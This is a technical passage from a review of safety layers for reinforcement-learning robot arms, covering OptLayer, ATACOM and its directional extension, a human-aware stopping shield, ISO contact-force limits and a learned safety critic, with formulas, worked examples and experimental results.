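where $\dot d$ is the rate of change of the distance, $d_m$ the smallest distance allowed and $\xi$ a speed. With $d_M = 0.2$ m, $d_m = 0.05$ m and $\xi = 0.3$ m/s, the arm may approach an obstacle at up to 0.1 m/s from a distance of 0.1 m. At 0.05 m it may not approach at all, and at 0.02 m it must retreat at 0.06 m/s or more. This is a control barrier condition with $h = d - d_m$.

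The constraint is linear in the joint speeds. Suppose each radian of shoulder movement brings the arm 0.5 m closer to the obstacle, and each radian of elbow movement 0.3 m. The limit of 0.1 m/s then becomes

$$0.5\,\omega_1 + 0.3\,\omega_2 \le 0.1.$$

The shoulder may turn quickly towards the obstacle if the elbow pulls back at the same time.

In simulation, the arm learned to reach a target near a floating obstacle. Pham and colleagues compared four ways of learning over 7,000 episodes, using the on-policy algorithm TRPO.

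| Executed commands | Commands used for learning | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| uncorrected | proposed | 5,350 |
| corrected | proposed | 4,950 |
| corrected | corrected | never |
| corrected | both, with a penalty on unsafe proposals | 3,250 |

The arm had no collisions in any of the three versions with the layer. Without it, the arm learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. Learning only from corrected commands failed, a known risk with on-policy algorithms. The layer added 4 milliseconds to each step, but the version that learned from both corrected and uncorrected commands still reached the reward of 700 about two hours sooner than unprotected training.

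The researchers then tested policies on a physical arm. The policy trained without the layer knocked over a balloon on its way to the target, while the best protected policy went around it. The protected arm also followed a target on a toy train and backed away from an approaching obstacle, although its training had included neither. In another test, an arm learned a simpler task from scratch on the real hardware, with a cake as the obstacle, and didn't touch the cake in six hours of training. This was an early demonstration that a safety layer could protect real objects while a policy was still learning, but the target and the cake stayed in the same place throughout.

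### ATACOM: commands that already respect the limit

OptLayer corrects commands after the policy proposes them. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) instead gives the agent a new set of commands that respect the limits by construction. The method first appeared in 2021. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues developed its theory in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) and used it to train a physical robot.

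Take a tool that must stay to the left of a line. Let $s$ be its position, with the line at zero, so the limit is $s \le 0$. ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$ and turns the inequality into an equation:

$$s + \mu = 0.$$

Here the slack $\mu$ is the distance to the line, so it measures the room left rather than allowing a violation, as slack did in the earlier quadratic programs. All pairs $(s, \mu)$ that satisfy the equation form the *constraint manifold*, and the agent may only move in directions that keep the pair on it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) compares this to a point that stays on a sphere by always moving along its surface.

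The method also prescribes how fast the slack can change. If $u$ is the tool's speed, the slack changes at a rate of $\alpha(\mu)\,w$, where $w$ is a second, virtual command and $\alpha$ is zero at the line and grows with distance from it. To preserve the equation, the two commands must satisfy

$$u + \alpha(\mu)\,w = 0.$$

The only directions that do so are multiples of $(\alpha, -1)$. The agent chooses a number $a$, which says how far to go in this direction, and the tool moves at

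$$u = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;a, \qquad \alpha(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu} - 1.$$

The table gives the tool's speed as a share of the agent's command, for two values of $\beta$ in units of 1/m.

| Distance to the line | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 99% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 86% | 100% |
| 5 cm | 54% | 96% |
| 1 cm | 10% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Movement parallel to the line isn't affected. With $\beta = 10$ and a distance of 5 cm, a command of 1 m/s towards the line and 1 m/s along it becomes 0.54 m/s towards the line and 1 m/s along it.

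The calculation needs only matrix operations, so it doesn't require solving a quadratic program. ATACOM also avoids action aliasing away from the line, but like a ray mask, it changes safe commands as well as unsafe ones.

### Drift, delay and other assumptions

The full controller has two more terms. The first compensates for changes in the distance that the agent didn't cause. If the line moves towards the tool at 0.1 m/s, this term moves the tool back at 2 mm/s when the line is 20 cm away, rising to 0.1 m/s when the line reaches the tool. The second term pulls the tool back if it has crossed the line.

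The tool can cross the line because a digital controller holds each command for a short time. With $\beta = 300$ and a distance of 1 cm, the tool would still move at almost the full commanded speed. At 1 m/s and 50 commands a second, it would travel 2 cm before the next correction and end up 1 cm past the line. A larger $\beta$ therefore gives the agent more freedom but requires a faster controller. The developers acknowledge in the Robohub article that violations cannot be zero because of this delay, although faster control can make them arbitrarily small.

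Liu and colleagues prove that in continuous time, a system that starts on the manifold stays on it, and that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations. The proof requires that the robot's model is known and that its motors can carry out the corrections. It also requires that the arm is never at more limits at once than it has independent commands, which means at most seven for an arm with seven joints.

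If the agent commands accelerations, a limit on position alone isn't enough, as with the braking car. Limiting the speed of approach according to the distance solves this. For example, the rule $\dot s \le -2s$ lets the tool approach at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away. The rule must still leave the motors enough distance to brake, which ATACOM doesn't ensure by itself.

### Learning air hockey on a real arm

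Air hockey is a demanding test because the robot has to move fast just above a hard table. A seven-joint arm must hit a puck into the opposite goal without pushing its mallet into the table or the surrounding wall. Liu and colleagues used 14 limits on joint angles, two on the height of the mallet, three on its position over the table and two on the height of other parts of the arm.

In simulation, with the joints' top speed set accurately, the robot broke a limit in 0.1% of episodes. The researchers attribute these violations mainly to the 50 Hz control rate and to tracking errors. They then gave ATACOM incorrect top speeds, from 50% to 150% of the true value. Values that were too low led to slower shots and generally fewer violations. When the values were too high, ATACOM sometimes commanded movements that the joints couldn't make, and violations increased.

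A policy trained in simulation scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of attempts on the real table. The researchers continued training on the real robot for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. The success rate first fell, then rose to 71% in 100 test shots. A conventional planning method scored 30% of the time, although it hit the puck harder. The largest constraint violation measured in the tests stayed close to zero.

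This is stronger evidence than a simulation can provide, because the arm improved at a fast task involving contact while the layer enforced its limits. But it is one training experiment with one robot, and the policy had already learned the basics in simulation.

Moving obstacles were more difficult. In a separate simulation, a simple controller steered a robot to a target among ten obstacles that followed fixed paths at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed. The robot succeeded in 87% of episodes when ATACOM had the obstacles' exact velocities, in 58% when it estimated them from noisy positions and in 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Even with exact velocities, the robot can be too slow to get away. Several obstacles can also trap it, which the developers compare in the Robohub article to predators surrounding their prey. ATACOM handles only the current step and doesn't plan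 ahead to avoid the trap.

### Slowing the approach but not the retreat, 2026

The formula for the tool on the left of the line also applies to commands that move the tool away from the line. With $\beta = 10$, a tool 1 cm from the line retreats at only 10% of the commanded speed. An agent that has reached a limit therefore has difficulty leaving it, which restricts exploration without improving safety.

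*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its version, ATACOM-DC, first compensates for drift, then calculates whether the proposed command would bring the robot closer to each limit. It effectively switches off the limits that the robot is moving away from. Suppose the tool is 5 cm from a wall on its right and 1 cm from a wall in front, and the agent commands 1 m/s to the right and 1 m/s backwards. Both methods reduce the rightward speed to 0.54 m/s, but the original also reduces the backward speed to 0.10 m/s, while ATACOM-DC allows the full 1 m/s.

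Magliano and colleagues tested the change in simulation with 15 random seeds, on a quadrotor and on air hockey with a three-joint and a seven-joint arm. The change consistently sped up learning and generally improved final performance. Violations remained close to zero. They were somewhat higher at the start of training, when the agent had more freedom to move, and later were mostly similar to or lower than the original method's. With the seven-joint arm, the faster movements caused small violations because the model left out motor torques and the low-level controller.

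The researchers argue that the extension keeps the original guarantee for a perfect model, since it changes the method's behaviour only for safe actions. This argument seems to have a gap when two limits meet at a sharp angle. Suppose the tool's position $(x, y)$ must satisfy

$$x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -0.8x + 0.6y \le 0,$$

and the tool is at the tip of the corner, at $(0, 0)$. The agent commands $(1, 1)$. This would change the left-hand side of the second limit by −0.2 per second, so the layer switches that limit off. The first limit then removes the movement in $x$, which leaves $(0, 1)$. But $(0, 1)$ raises the left-hand side of the second limit by 0.6 per second, so the tool leaves the permitted area. Checking the limits again after the correction would catch this. The problem doesn't arise at the right-angled corners of an air hockey table, but limits on a jointed arm can meet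 at any angle in the space of joint commands.

### Stopping before a person can touch the arm

A person can reach into the arm's path at any moment, and nobody can specify the hand's movement in advance. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, see this unpredictability as a problem for OptLayer. They add that OptLayer's guarantee holds only if it solves the quadratic program exactly within the available time. Their own shield ensures that the arm stops completely before a person could touch it.

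The agent chooses a new target position for the joints every 0.2 s, and the shield checks the movement every 4 ms.

1. The shield plans a short piece of the intended movement, followed by an emergency stop along the same path.
2. It calculates every place the person's body could reach before the arm stops. It assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a value from an ISO standard on the placement of safety equipment, and allows for errors in the measured positions.
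3. It encloses the arm and the body in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and tests whether any two of them overlap.
4. If none do, the arm executes the next piece of the movement. Otherwise it carries out the emergency stop from the previous successful check.

A verified stop is therefore always available, as with the earlier escape plans. The frequent checks matter because a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm in 0.2 s but only 8 mm in 4 ms.

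With the braking limits in Thumm and Althoff's experiments, a joint turning at 2 rad/s takes about 0.23 s to stop. In that time, a person's hand can travel 45 cm, and a point on the arm 0.6 m from the joint travels another 14 cm. At 1 rad/s, the two distances total about 29 cm. An arm that slows down near people can therefore work much closer to them.

Thumm and Althoff trained an agent with and without the shield on a simulated six-joint arm, next to a person whose movements came from motion-capture recordings. With random targets, the unshielded arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes. The shielded arm had no such collisions, and both agents eventually reached about 65% of the targets. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended with the person walking into the stationary arm. The guarantee, which corresponds to the *passive safety* that Krasowski and colleagues describe, allows this kind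 of contact.

The researchers also placed the person directly in the arm's way. The agent without the shield collided in nearly every episode during the first half of training and never learned to reach the target. The shielded agent learned to go around the person, probably because collisions no longer ended its episodes early.

All of this took place in simulation, and the person's movements came from one recording with small changes in position and timing, so the person didn't react to the robot. The proof covers much more varied movements, but it relies on tracking the whole body within known error bounds. It also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, although Thumm and Althoff refer to a method that allows for deviations from the path.

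### How hard a robot may touch someone

Stopping before contact is impractical if a robot has to hand over a tool or share a small workspace. International standards therefore describe a second approach, in which the robot may touch a person, but only gently. ISO published limits for this in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and incorporated them into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The limits on force and pressure differ by body part and are based on the point at which contact begins to hurt. They are stricter when the body part is trapped against something than when it can move away.

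A force limit can be turned into a speed limit. Suppose a part of the arm with an effective mass $m_R$ strikes a body part of mass $m_H$, which behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the impact, the largest force $F$ satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad m = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H},$$

so the relative speed may be at most

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{m\,k}}.$$

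As an example with made-up values, if the arm's effective mass is 6 kg, the body part's is 3 kg, the stiffness is 50,000 N/m and the force limit is 160 N, then $m$ is 2 kg and the highest permitted speed is about 0.5 m/s. A safety layer can enforce this speed limit with a constraint like OptLayer's. For the same shoulder and elbow as before and a person standing still, the constraint would be $0.5\,\omega_1 + 0.3\,\omega_2 \le 0.5$.

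The layer has to limit the speed in advance because the force rises too quickly for it to react. In this example the force peaks after about 10 ms, while a controller running at 50 Hz sends a command only every 20 ms.

Limiting speed doesn't protect someone whom the arm slowly presses against a table, because the force then depends on the motors. A joint that delivers 150 N m pushes with 250 N at a distance of 0.6 m, well above the limit of 160 N, even if the motor is within its rating. A torque limit that protects the motor may therefore be far too high to protect a person. The pressure also depends on the tool. A force of 160 N produces 40 N/cm² when spread over 4 cm² but 320 N/cm² on an edge of 0.5 cm², so an arm that pushes with little force can still be dangerous if it carries a blade.

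### Guarding a policy that is already trained

Many robots will run policies that someone else trained without any safety layer, perhaps by imitating people. Retraining these policies may be expensive or impossible. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Chen and Nan (2026) leave the policy unchanged and train a separate guard that checks each command before the robot executes it.

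The guard uses a critic with two outputs. One estimates the risk of a collision, and the other estimates a cost that rises earlier, as the robot gets close to an obstacle or approaches it too fast. If both are low, the robot executes the command. At moderate risk, the guard samples nearby commands and follows the critic's gradient to find a correction, which it accepts only if the correction lowers the risk and stays close to the original command. At high risk, a learned recovery policy briefly takes over.

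The critic first learns from recordings that include dangerous situations. The critic and the recovery policy then continue to learn while the guarded robot operates. The critic, the recovery policy and the original policy are all learned, so the executed command is not formally guaranteed to be safe. If the critic underestimates a risk, the guard lets the command through.

The results varied between tasks, all of them simulated.

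| Task | Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Episodes with a collision | 59% | 29% |
| Large maze | Episodes with a collision | 65% | 41% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | Episodes with a collision | 70% | 0% |
| Arm moving an object past a wall | Episodes without a collision | 9 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

With Chen and Nan's guard, the arm still reached its target every time on the reaching task, and its average smallest clearance rose from 3.9 to 13.2 mm. It had no collisions in 100 episodes, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. On the task with the wall, the guard raised the success rate from 90% to 95%, probably because the original policy sometimes got stuck against the wall. The guard is clearly useful for reducing damage to equipment, but 20 collisions in 150 episodes would be unacceptable near people.

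The same arrangement could protect a robot controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The guard needs the distances to obstacles, but not the instruction. Such a model doesn't normally output these distances, so a separate perception system has to supply them, and it may miss an object that the model detects. Some of these models produce a sequence of movements from a single image. If a sequence lasts one second, a hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 2 m before the model processes another image, so the guard must check every movement in the sequence against fresh measurements.

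A guard for a trained policy doesn't have to be learned. OptLayer can correct commands from any policy and leaves safe ones unchanged, and Thumm and Althoff's shield only needs a target position for the joints. ATACOM is harder to add after training because it would slow a policy that had learned to move fast close to its limits. An engineer could combine learned and verified guards by placing a verified stop after a learned guard that makes small, early corrections. Any guarantee would then come from the verified stop, and the learned guard would mainly reduce how often the robot has to use it.
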